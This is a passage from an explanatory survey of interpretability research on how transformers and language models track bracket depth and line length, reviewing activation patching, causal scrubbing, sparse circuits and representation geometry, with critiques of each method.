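Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching to find where the lookup happens. They changed the type of an opening bracket, kept the cases where this made the network predict the wrong closing bracket, and copied hidden states from the original run into the altered one. Copying the state at the prediction position had no effect before the second layer's attention, but at any stage after it, copying restored the right answer every time.

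The researchers point out that the perfect recovery was guaranteed. After the last attention layer, no more information from the rest of the string can reach that position, so copying its state reproduces the original output whatever method the network uses. Jiang treats the same perfect score at the last layer of another network only as a check that the code works.

Copying the state before the second layer restored essentially none of the right answers. It would have restored at least some of them if the first layer had already brought the bracket's type to that position, so the type must have arrived through the second layer's attention.

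That doesn't hold for every network trained this way. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting weights, one network reached similar accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. They leave this as an open question. The first layer receives only the symbols and their positions, so it can't search using a depth computed by an earlier layer.

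### The same test on subject-verb agreement

Sharma and colleagues then trained networks of the same design on sentences built from a template. Each sentence had one subject followed by up to three phrases containing other nouns, and the network had to choose a singular or plural verb at the end. Finding the subject is much like finding the top of the stack, since other nouns come between the subject and the verb. Four networks scored between 99.2% and 99.4%, regardless of how many nouns came in between.

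In three of them, masking the second-layer link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when both layers were masked. A knockout in one layer can therefore miss a lookup that the network performs partly in another, just as deleting one copy of a count can have no effect.

The agreement task adds less to the case against depth. Its counterpart to depth is the number of intervening nouns, which doesn't affect which verb is correct, so we wouldn't expect the network to use it. Sharma and colleagues' main evidence about this noun count is that a probe for it failed badly on new kinds of sentence, with an R² of −12.3. This measures whether the count can be decoded, not whether the network uses it. The sentences also differ from ordinary English because they follow a rigid template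 that removes the usual redundant clues to agreement.

### Why deleting depth ruined Shuffle-6

Singh found that deleting a depth direction reduced whole-string accuracy on Shuffle-6 to nearly zero, while Sharma and colleagues found no effect on Dyck-(k,m). The two tasks require different information in the final hidden state.

| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Shuffle-6 | Dyck-(k,m) with 20 to 40 bracket types |
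| Attention layers | One | Two |
| Scored prediction | Every valid next symbol | Type of a distant closing bracket |
| Information it requires | Which of the six depths are above zero | Type of the stack top |
| State altered | Final hidden state | Final hidden state, most likely |
| Effect of deleting depth | Whole-string accuracy falls to nearly zero | None |

In Shuffle-6, the output layer needs information about all six depths at every position, which looking up a single bracket can't supply. In Dyck-(k,m), once the second layer has copied the type of the bracket on top of the stack, the output layer needs depth only at the depth limit, and the accuracy score doesn't test that case.

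Both results are therefore what we would expect if the output layer reads only the information its task requires. Both experiments probably intervened after the last attention layer, so neither is good evidence about how the network computed that information. They also don't show whether transformers in general use depth.

Jiang shows more cleanly how much the training task matters, because the strings stay the same. One group of transformers learned to output the type of the stack top in Dyck-2 strings, and another learned to output the depth. Jiang probed both groups for the type of the stack top at positions where the bracket counts and the last four symbols gave no clue. At the third of four layers, the probe scored 96.1% on the first group and 54.3% on the second; guessing would score 50%. The networks trained on depth had apparently not kept the bracket types in a form the probe could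 read.

### Attention patterns unlike a stack

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found attention to the stack top in two-layer transformers with four heads per layer before Sharma and colleagues tested it. They called a network compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket that left others open, at least one second-layer head attended most to the new stack top.

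Networks that received a start symbol before each string were perfectly compatible at the lengths seen in training. Networks trained on Dyck-2 without the start symbol were hardly ever compatible, yet their accuracy at those lengths was also close to perfect, so they must have used some other method. On longer strings, of 76 to 100 symbols, they scored 14.52%, compared with 93.34% for networks with the start symbol.

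In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why transformers can use other methods. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They prove that such a network can make the best possible predictions at every length only if its second layer satisfies the "balance condition". This condition requires an opening bracket and its partner to cancel out in what the attention head collects, because a closed pair should not affect what comes next.

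The proof adds more and more copies of a matched pair, such as `()`, to the same string. Each copy leaves the stack unchanged, so the prediction must stay the same. If each pair left even a small uncancelled contribution, enough copies would outweigh everything else, including the type of the bracket on top of the stack. On strings of limited length, the cancellation can be imperfect, but the leftover from each pair has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N for strings of length N.

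This condition is much weaker than a requirement to attend to the stack top. Wen and colleagues prove that even uniform attention, with the same weight on every symbol so far, can satisfy it. Suppose each opening bracket contributes a vector v for its type and depth, and its partner contributes the same vector with the opposite sign. For `()[()`, the sum is

$$v_{\text{round},1} - v_{\text{round},1} + v_{\text{square},1} + v_{\text{round},2} - v_{\text{round},2} = v_{\text{square},1}$$

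Only the open square bracket remains in the sum. When several brackets are open, the sum contains all of them, each labelled with its depth, and the rest of the layer can use the current depth to pick out the top one. Such a network uses stored depth to choose the closing bracket, and its attention never singles out the top of the stack. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, accuracy was above 99%.

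Knockout could mislead us about this network. If we masked its link to the square bracket in `()[()`, the sum would be zero, as if no bracket were open. Accuracy would presumably collapse, as it did for Sharma and colleagues, even though the head gives no special attention to the square bracket. Knockout shows that the information came through the link, but not that the network looked up that bracket in particular.

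Masking other links helps to tell the two methods apart. In the uniform network, masking the first `(` would leave its partner's contribution uncancelled, so many random links should matter. Sharma and colleagues found that random links hardly mattered and that the stack top received at least 98% of the attention. Together with the knockout, these results are good evidence that their networks look up the stack top.

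Training doesn't always lead to a lookup, though. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols from Dyck-(2,4), and all of them predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. They compared the attention patterns of 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights by adding up the squared differences between each pair's attention weights on the same string. The sum averaged 2.20 with position signals and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Most of the networks' attention patterns did not resemble a stack.

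Sharma and colleagues may have found more consistent results because they used different languages. The construction in Wen and colleagues' proof needs roughly one direction for every combination of bracket type and depth. For Dyck-(2,4) that is about 8 directions, so the whole stack fits easily into the 50 dimensions Wen and colleagues used. Dyck-(20,10) would need about 200, and Sharma and colleagues had at most 64. A lookup needs to carry only one bracket type at a time, so it may be the easier solution when there are many types.

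The balance condition helps explain which networks handle long strings well. Wen and colleagues tested theirs on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, and found that networks with larger uncancelled contributions tended to do worse. They then added a training penalty for networks whose predictions changed when matched pairs were put in front of a string. The penalty reduced the uncancelled contributions and improved accuracy on long strings. Someone looking only at the attention pattern wouldn't have predicted this improvement, because cancellation also depends on what each bracket contributes.

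An attention pattern that looks meaningful can even be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, so that the output at each position was the symbol already there. It was more than 90% accurate, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. That pattern doesn't help with copying, because the residual stream already carries each symbol to the output and the network can copy without using attention.

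## How can an account of the whole counting procedure be tested?

An experiment that deletes or moves a stored count tests only one step of the counting procedure. A complete account has to cover four steps: the network detects each bracket, accumulates the brackets into some quantity, compares that quantity with a threshold, and turns the result into an output.

Each step in an account could pass its own test even if most of the network's performance came from a pathway the account leaves out. Researchers have therefore tried to test whole accounts at once. One method is to scramble everything the account treats as irrelevant and check whether the network still answers correctly. The other is to use the account to predict which inputs the network will get wrong, then test it on them.

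### A network that checks parentheses

The first approach comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. One of its test cases was a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, trained to classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Each position can attend to both earlier and later brackets, and the network produces its output at a marker in front of the string. It was 99.99% accurate on random strings, about a quarter of which were balanced.

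The team had already studied this network by hand. They believed that it works from right to left, as follows.

1. **Detection.** A first-layer head collects a vector from each bracket. The vectors for opening and closing brackets point in almost exactly opposite directions.
2. **Accumulation.** At position i, the same head attends about equally to every bracket from there to the end of the string. Its output therefore encodes $p_i$, the proportion of those brackets that are opening ones.
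3. **Thresholding.** The feed-forward layers compare these proportions with one half. The string passes the count test if $p_1$ is exactly one half, and the depth test if no $p_i$ is above one half.
4. **Output.** One head in the second layer and one in the third carry the result of the count test to the marker. Another third-layer head checks whether the depth test failed anywhere. The network accepts the string if both tests pass.

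The depth test works because each opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket to its right. If more than half of the brackets in the last part of a string are opening brackets, at least one of them has no match.

| String | Proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end | Count test | Depth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0.50, 0.33, 0, 0 | Pass | Pass |
| `())(` | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 1 | Pass | Fail |
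| `()))` | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | Fail | Pass |

The proportion contains depth in a disguised form:

$$1 - 2p_i = \frac{\text{closing brackets} - \text{opening brackets}}{\text{all brackets from } i \text{ to the end}}$$

This is depth divided by length again, measured from the right-hand end.

### Swapping what should not matter

Causal scrubbing turns such an account into a list of swaps that should be harmless if the account is right. Suppose the network is judging `(())`. According to the account, the third-layer head for the depth test contributes only a pass or a fail, so we can replace its output with its output on any other string that passes, such as `()))`. The two heads for the count test can take their outputs from strings that pass that test, such as `())(`. Every other direct input to the final classifier comes from a random string.

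If the account is right, the network should still accept, even though no part of it has processed `(())` and both example replacements are unbalanced. The output should not change under scrubbing, whereas the interchange interventions in earlier experiments looked for a particular change. Scrubbing also makes every permitted swap at once, so the whole account gets a single score.

A more detailed account permits more swaps. If the account also states how a head computes its result, we can swap that head's inputs between strings that agree on the relevant feature, and continue in the same way back towards the model's input. The test of the most detailed account of the parenthesis checker combined parts of up to 51 strings in one run.

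Redwood Research scored the results by cross-entropy loss. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003. Giving each string the network's verdict on another random string raised it to 4.30. The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - 0.0003}{4.30}$$

so it is 100% for the intact network and about 0% for random verdicts. The researchers calculated the loss of a constant guess only after publication. The percentage in that row comes from applying the same formula.

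| Account or comparison | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: count test and depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Refined account: the count test also requires the first bracket to be an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Refined, plus how the network computes the count test | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Refined, plus the depth test at each separate position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
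| All of these combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess: 26% chance of balanced | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Verdict on a random string | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The refinement came from strings such as `)(()`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but begin with a closing one. Under the simple account, these strings pass the count test, so their activations can replace those of a balanced string. But the count-test heads signal "unbalanced" on these strings. Ruling out such swaps cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65.

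The depth test was harder to describe exactly. To check the description position by position, the researchers took the third-layer head's input at each of up to 40 positions from a different string. A failure at any position makes this head reject, so one false alarm is enough. If each position had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 87% of balanced strings with 40 brackets would produce at least one. The first version of this experiment recovered only 77%. The score rose to 84% when the account included the small amount of attention that the first-layer head also gives to earlier brackets.

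Errors in the two halves of the account then added up. The combined loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of 0.53 and 0.68.

### How much does 72% explain?

The combined account does worse than a constant guess. Someone who ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

which is less than half of 1.22. On the recovered-loss scale, this guess scores 87%, about the same as the simple account. The scale makes partial accounts look good because its zero point is so poor. A network that is confidently wrong does much worse than one that knows nothing.

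The researchers replied that the comparison is unfair for the same reason. The intact network's outputs are very confident, and scrubbing preserves that confidence even when it makes the verdict wrong. They expected the scrubbed network to beat the constant guess easily if someone rescaled its outputs to a more suitable confidence.

The scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". If it had reported 82% confidence every time, its loss would have been 0.47, slightly better than the constant guess. So the combined account captures something about the network, but on these figures it is far from fully explaining the original network's 99.99% accuracy.

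In a second comparison, the researchers tested whether the count-test heads depend on the first-layer head, as the account requires, and recovered 88%. They then replaced the first-layer head's contribution with its output on a completely random string. This should have destroyed the count, but the score fell only to 84%.

They described the difference as significant and took it as evidence that this head matters. The standard error of each loss was about one percentage point on this scale, so the difference is probably real. But it is small for a step that the whole count test is supposed to depend on. This may be because the two tests overlap. A string with too many opening brackets fails both, so the depth-test head can reject it without the count test.

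This also limits what we can conclude from a further test of the proportion itself. The researchers predicted the first-layer head's output from the proportion alone, along a single direction, and scrambled the rest, and the score stayed at 88%. The result fits the claim that later parts use only the proportion, but scrambling the head's entire output would have lowered the score by only four points.

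### Wrong accounts that score well

Another weakness of the method is that an incomplete account can score well. The simple account left out a check that the network performs but still recovered 88%, and the researchers noted that they couldn't have told from this score alone that anything was missing. Most strings that pass the simple count test also pass the refined one, so most swaps did no harm. Redwood Research acknowledges that scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, and that it barely penalises an account for confusing features that usually occur together.

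An account can even score better after becoming less plausible. When the researchers split the depth-test head's input into several terms and drew each from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84% because mixing the terms weakened the effect of the false alarms. They rejected this improvement as unjustified, because an account that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same one. They proposed having an adversary choose, from the swaps an account permits, those that lower its score most.

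Scheurer and colleagues looked for such failures in small computations whose structure they knew (*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, 2023). In one, a program added four digits in a fixed order. The correct account had a loss of zero, and accounts with the wrong order had higher losses the more steps they got wrong. But they also built cases in which scrubbing accepted a false account, because the swaps improved some answers and worsened others by the same amount. Comparing the results for each input, instead of only the averages, would expose many of these cases.

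Scrubbing also can't test details missing from the account. Scheurer and colleagues give the example of a part labelled "sorts the list", which could use any sorting method. Likewise, a part labelled "checks for equal numbers of brackets" could subtract one total from the other or compare a proportion with one half. To tell these methods apart, we must add the intermediate quantity to the account and scrub it too.

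### Checking each operation separately

A single score for the whole procedure makes it hard to see which step is wrong. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), Lu, Schmidt and Zhao instead tested each operation in a written specification. The task was to add one to a binary number, for example turning 0111 into 1000. This task doesn't involve brackets, but adding one is a basic step in any counter that stores its total in binary.

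The specification has three operations for each digit of the answer: retrieving the old digit, checking whether every digit to its right is 1 (the carry), and flipping the old digit if so. Lu and colleagues turned the specification into predictions about a network that had learned the task from examples, rather than compiling it into network weights as Tracr would. They then used distributed alignment search to look for each operation in the trained network.

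In two-layer transformers trained on 16-digit numbers, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.98 for the old digit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the new digit. Each score was highest in the layer where the specification placed that operation. After the first attention layer, for instance, the old digit was available, while the scores for the other two were near the chance level of 0.5.

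In the same experiment, linear probes read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the probes' directions gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82, so a direction that is accurate enough to read a variable may not be accurate enough to change it.

The controls are less convincing. Lu and colleagues replaced the program's final operation, and its IIA fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. But the altered program no longer adds one correctly, so a network that does was unlikely to match it. A stronger control would be a program that solves the same task another way, for example by finding the rightmost 0 and flipping everything from there onwards. The new digit is also an easy variable to move, because by the last layer it is nearly the same as the output.

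The study tests only one step of counting, a single increment. The network receives the whole number each time and never has to keep a total while reading a sequence.

### A small circuit for nested lists

Months after causal scrubbing was published, one co-author wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret its percentages. They suggested judging an explanation by what it lets people do, such as construct inputs that fool the network. The test on the parenthesis checker had given little opportunity for this, because it used only random strings, on which the network made almost no mistakes.

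In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how a network counts and used what they learned to fool it. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it easier to trace a computation from beginning to end.

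For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. The nodes of a circuit here are single neurons or channels, and the edges are the nonzero weights between them. One task was to finish a Python list with `]` if it was flat and `]]` if it was nested.

The simplified circuit for this task has seven nodes and four edges, and it covers all four steps.

The vector for an opening square bracket activates three channels in the residual stream, which serve as bracket detectors. An attention head in an early layer combines them into a single value that is high at opening brackets. The head's attention scores hardly vary, so it attends evenly and averages this value over the context. It writes the average to one residual channel, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth.

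A later head turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. It divides its attention between the text and a sink, which has a fixed score and adds nothing to the output. The list depth sets how strongly the head attends to the text. If there is only one symbol to attend to, that symbol gets less than 1% of the attention when its score is five below the sink's, and more than 99% when its score is five above. The head therefore adds almost nothing to the output for flat lists and makes `]]` more likely for nested ones.

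The small numbers leave out parts of the network that seemed redundant. Gao and colleagues removed these parts and strengthened two of the remaining values to compensate. One of the removed parts was another attention layer that amplifies the depth channel. To check that it was redundant, they replaced its contribution to that channel with a scaled copy of the earlier layer's contribution. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per symbol, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The copy therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the effect, which is good evidence that the layer is mostly redundant.

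### Is the circuit in the full network?

Gao and colleagues tested whether each circuit was sufficient by freezing every node outside it at its average value and checking that the network still performed the task. They tested whether the circuit was necessary by freezing only its own nodes, which made performance much worse.

The sufficiency test is weaker than it sounds, because the search already favors circuits that pass it. An algorithm that can choose which of thousands of nodes to freeze may find a combination that produces the right answers in a way the full network does not.

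Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, showed that this can happen. He repeated the method on language tasks, including one in which the network had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. He replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task.

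Drori also found that one head attended strongly to the name in the original network but spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence in the extracted circuit, because the search had removed the parts that directed it. The central step in the nested-list circuit for counting is also attention spread evenly, so we need to check whether this occurs in the full network too.

Drori didn't examine the bracket circuit. He mostly froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages, and he thought this might have made his circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Freezing a node at its average is an easier test than giving it values from random inputs. Their necessity test helps, but many parts can be necessary without working as the account describes.

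### Mistakes that the circuit predicts

An average depends on the length of the context as well as the number of brackets, so a network that computes one should make particular mistakes. We can look for these mistakes in the full network, with nothing frozen.

Suppose the threshold between flat and nested lists is 0.15. The table compares the average with an exact depth counter that also counts brackets in comments.

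| Context | Correct ending | Average of the detector | Ending from the average | Ending from exact depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens | `]` | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list, 2 in 10 | `]]` | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list, 2 in 40 | `]]` | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched `[`, 2 in 12 | `]` | 0.17 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after another list that has closed, 2 in 12 | `]` | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |

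A nested list of 40 tokens has a lower average than a flat list of ten, so no single threshold can classify both correctly. Gao and colleagues found that the full network did fail on long nested lists, closing only one bracket. The failures tracked the activation of the list-depth channel, which shrank as the list grew.

They also caused the opposite error. When they put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, the network predicted `]]`.

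Predicting new mistakes is a demanding test because every correct algorithm gives the same answers on ordinary inputs. Suppose we think averaging and exact counting are equally likely, and that a network has a 90% chance of failing on long lists in this way if it averages and a 10% chance if it counts exactly. Seeing the failure would make averaging nine times as likely as exact counting. A right answer on a short list wouldn't change the odds, because both accounts predict it.

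The long-list mistake is better evidence of an average than the comment mistake, because an exact counter, or even a full stack, would also make the comment mistake unless it could recognise comments. The comment mistake shows only that the network's decision depends on earlier brackets.

A general loss of accuracy on long inputs would have been weak evidence, because networks often do worse on them for other reasons. But the account predicted which wrong answer the network would give and which internal value would fall with it. This result also partly answers the doubt about extracted circuits, because if the evenly spread attention had been a side effect of freezing nodes, there would have been no particular reason to expect this mistake from the full network.

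The last row of the table suggests testing the network on inputs that contain a list that has already closed. The circuit as Gao and colleagues describe it detects opening brackets but doesn't subtract closing ones, so a closed list should raise the average as much as an unmatched bracket, although it leaves the depth unchanged. If the network handled such cases correctly, the account would be missing a step that cancels closed pairs.

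Both this network and the parenthesis checker appear to store depth as a proportion rather than a whole number. This causes fewer problems for the parenthesis checker, because equal numbers of opening and closing brackets give a proportion of one half at any length, so the threshold never has to move. The margin does shrink as strings get longer. With two more closing brackets than opening ones, the proportion of opening brackets is 0.25 in a string of four and 0.475 in a string of 40.

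In the list task, the network must tell a depth of 1 from a depth of 2, and the proportions for those depths change with length. Bhattamishra and colleagues' proof about depth limits relies on the same problem in transformers with no position signal. Most of the networks that Gao and colleagues trained had no explicit position signal.

The long-list attack also worked on dense transformers of similar ability, whose weights are mostly nonzero, so the weakness is not limited to networks trained to be sparse. Averaging is a reasonable first guess for the dense networks too, but they could fail on long lists for a different reason, such as a lookup that becomes less precise with distance. To test this, an experimenter could look for a matching depth value in the dense network and raise it during a long list. If dilution causes the mistake, the prediction should change from `]` back to `]]`.

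## Do the methods hold for counts in models trained on ordinary text, code and images?

The rules of ordinary text and code are not fully known, unlike those of a bracket language. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and `)))` is often a single token, so the depth can fall by three in one step. Brackets in comments don't change the depth, but Gao and colleagues' list-closing network counted them anyway. A model may therefore track a slightly different quantity from the one the experimenter calculated.

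Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for bracket depth in three language models with 2.6 to 9.2 billion parameters. Their linear probe, which chose among eleven depths, was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data. They suspect that the probe relied on the bracket character, which predicts depth only loosely. It may also have memorised its examples, since it had only 4,000 and each hidden state contains more than 2,000 numbers.

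Bassi and Tomar also averaged the hidden states at each depth. A single direction accounted for over 90% of the variation among these averages, which they took as evidence of a one-dimensional representation of depth. But in the smallest model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 was clearly separate. A model that tracked only whether any bracket was open would produce much the same pattern. Some sparse features did rise with depth, so the model probably tracked more than that. Swapping three directions between tokens at different depths greatly reduced the probe's accuracy, but they didn't test whether the swap changed the model's output.

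### A count on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies the count of characters in a line, which matters in ordinary text with a fixed maximum line width, such as many emails, court rulings and source code files. To predict where a line breaks, a model must track the number of characters so far, work out how many more will fit, and compare that with the length of the next word. The text doesn't give the maximum width or the length of each token.

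The researchers rewrapped prose to widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability. A linear probe on an early layer recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, or a typical error of four or five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a winding curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation, which suggests that the model doesn't store the count along the probe's direction alone.

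A simplified curve shows how a good linear probe can miss this. Suppose a model stores a count n between 0 and 99 as a point on a helix:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{100},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{100},\ \frac{n}{100}\right)$$

A probe can read the count perfectly by multiplying the third coordinate by 100. The next table shows the effect of changing only that coordinate.

| State | Coordinates | Probe's reading | Nearest count on the curve |
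|---|---|---|---|
| Count of 25 | (0, 1, 0.25) | 25 | 25 |
| Count of 75 | (0, −1, 0.75) | 75 | 75 |
| Count of 25, third coordinate copied from 75 | (0, 1, 0.75) | 75 | 26 |
| Count of 25, third coordinate set to zero | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 24 |

If later layers respond to the nearest point on the curve, neither change will affect the output much. Both experiments would suggest that the model doesn't use the count, when in fact they barely changed it.

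A curve is useful to the model because of how attention heads compare things. A head multiplies a query by a key. If the character count i and the line width k both lay along straight lines, the score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing with i and has no peak where the two are equal. If they lie on a circle instead, the score is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i-k)}{T}$$

where T is the number of characters in a full turn. This is highest when i equals k. By rotating one circle slightly, a head can move the peak to a point just before the line is full. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, each with a different offset. The model needs several of them because a single head can give similar outputs at different distances from the end of the line, such as 5 and 17 characters.

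The counting is also spread over several heads. In the first layer, the output of each counting head lay almost along a straight line, and the curve appeared only when the outputs were added. Five of these heads together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. Looking for a single counter head would have failed, much as looking for a single counter neuron failed in the GRUs.

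Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They fitted linear probes to quantities such as a mixture of position and line width, which the model represents separately. They also didn't expect the model to store the line width only at line breaks. They found the right variables through a dictionary of 10 million sparse features learned without labels. Ten of the features were active over limited, overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The overlap suggested that the features marked points along a continuous curve.

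### Changing the count and fooling the counter

To test whether the model used the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the subspace that contained it. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break, so the deletion hadn't simply damaged the model's predictions in general.

They then changed the count in a particular sentence. Its last line had 42 characters, the implied width was 50, and the next word needed ten more, so the model predicted a line break. They replaced the count with

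$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state at tokens with a count of c. Restricting the change to six dimensions was enough to alter the model's choice between the word and the line break. Because the replacement was an average taken from real text, it moved the state along the curve instead of off it. The researchers made this change in three early layers and at the last two tokens, with the count at the earlier token set six characters lower to keep the two consistent.

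The researchers also looked for text that would make the model miscount. The counting heads normally attend to the previous line break to find where the line starts. In records of changes to source code, the same heads also attended to `@@`, which serves as a delimiter. When the researchers put `@@` into the ordinary sentence, some of the heads' attention moved to it, and the model stopped predicting the line break reliably.

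They repeated this with 180 pairs of characters. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it substantially were mostly delimiters from code, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to lower the probability more. This is good evidence about how the model finds the start of a line of text, but weaker evidence about the curve, because a model that counted along a straight line from the same starting point would make the same mistake.

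### The curve in open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open-weight models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) of T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents to 150 characters and fitted a linear probe to every layer of seven models. The averages formed smooth curves in most of the models. The table shows five of the models they reported on.

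| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | R² of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 |
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.363 |

The count is slightly easier to read with a probe from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts line breaks far more accurately. This difference in accuracy must come mostly from how the models use the count, or from how they store it in ways the probe doesn't measure.

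Sinii and Balagansky made no interventions, and it is not entirely clear whether they found the number of characters used in a line or the number remaining. Every line was about 150 characters wide, so the two numbers always added up to about 150, and a linear probe for one is also a probe for the other. Fitting the probe on one width and testing it on another would separate them, since after 40 characters an 80-character line has 40 remaining and a 150-character line has 110.

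Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did intervene on a model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. The averages lay on a helix-like curve, and three directions captured 96.8% of their variation. Deleting those directions sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

The researchers then tested whether moving the model's hidden states closer to an ideal helix would improve its accuracy. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct line breaks and another only to bring its hidden states closer to the helix. Finally, they copied the improved helix coordinates from each fine-tuned copy into the original model.

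| Version of the model | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuned to fit the helix | 7.3 |
| Original with the helix coordinates copied in from either fine-tuned model | 12.9 |

Training the model to fit the helix almost halved the error, but copying in the resulting helix hardly helped. Todd and colleagues conclude that the training also improved parts of the model they hadn't targeted. Without the copying experiment, we might have credited the whole improvement to a clearer representation of the count.

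The choice of directions may also explain why copying had little effect and deletion had a large one. Deletion removed the directions in which the averages varied most, while copying used directions taken from probes. These can differ, and Lu and colleagues had already found that a probe's directions can be unreliable for changing a variable.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, had more success in moving a length from one run to another. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and the beginning of a third, which the model normally predicts will be about as long as the first two. They then replaced the hidden states at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with states from a prompt whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters. After this change, the model predicted that the third string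 would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when it read the shorter strings.

They copied everything stored at the delimiters, so the experiment shows where the model stores the target length but not which directions represent it. To investigate the directions, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the queries and keys of three attention heads that count down to the target. Positions and target lengths lay on similar curves, and for two of the heads the match was closest where the position equalled the target. This resembles the arrangement in Claude, but it isn't a fully independent replication because two researchers worked on both studies.

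In another of their experiments, the prompt asked for a "10-word sentence". Patching the token "-word" between roughly layers 4 and 18 could change the length of the sentence, but patching it after layer 18 had almost no effect. A probe might still find the length at that token in later layers, but by then the model has already read it.

### Heads that favour different answers

The methods so far assume that a model has one main way to count. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found many partial ways to count in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave the models code to complete, such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs `)))`. The task had four versions, which needed one to four closing parentheses. Every model scored 100% on the versions that needed one or two, but all the GPT-2 models scored 0% on the version that needed four.

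Rai and colleagues multiplied each attention head's output by the model's output matrix to see which of the four answers the head directly favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate on exactly one version of the task, and six were that accurate on two. One head was almost perfect on all four versions, better than the full model's average of 96%.

The right answer was therefore often present but outweighed. To test this, the researchers ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on both three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses.

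The next example shows why deleting one head can be misleading in such a model. Head A always adds 2 to the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer. Head B also adds 2 where it is present, and head C reduces the lead. The model answers correctly if these contributions sum to more than zero.

| Contributions | Intact | Without A | With A doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A +2, C −3 | −1, wrong | −3, wrong | +1, right |
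| A +2, B +2, C −1 | +3, right | +1, right | +5, right |
| A +2, B +2, C −3 | +1, right | −1, wrong | +3, right |

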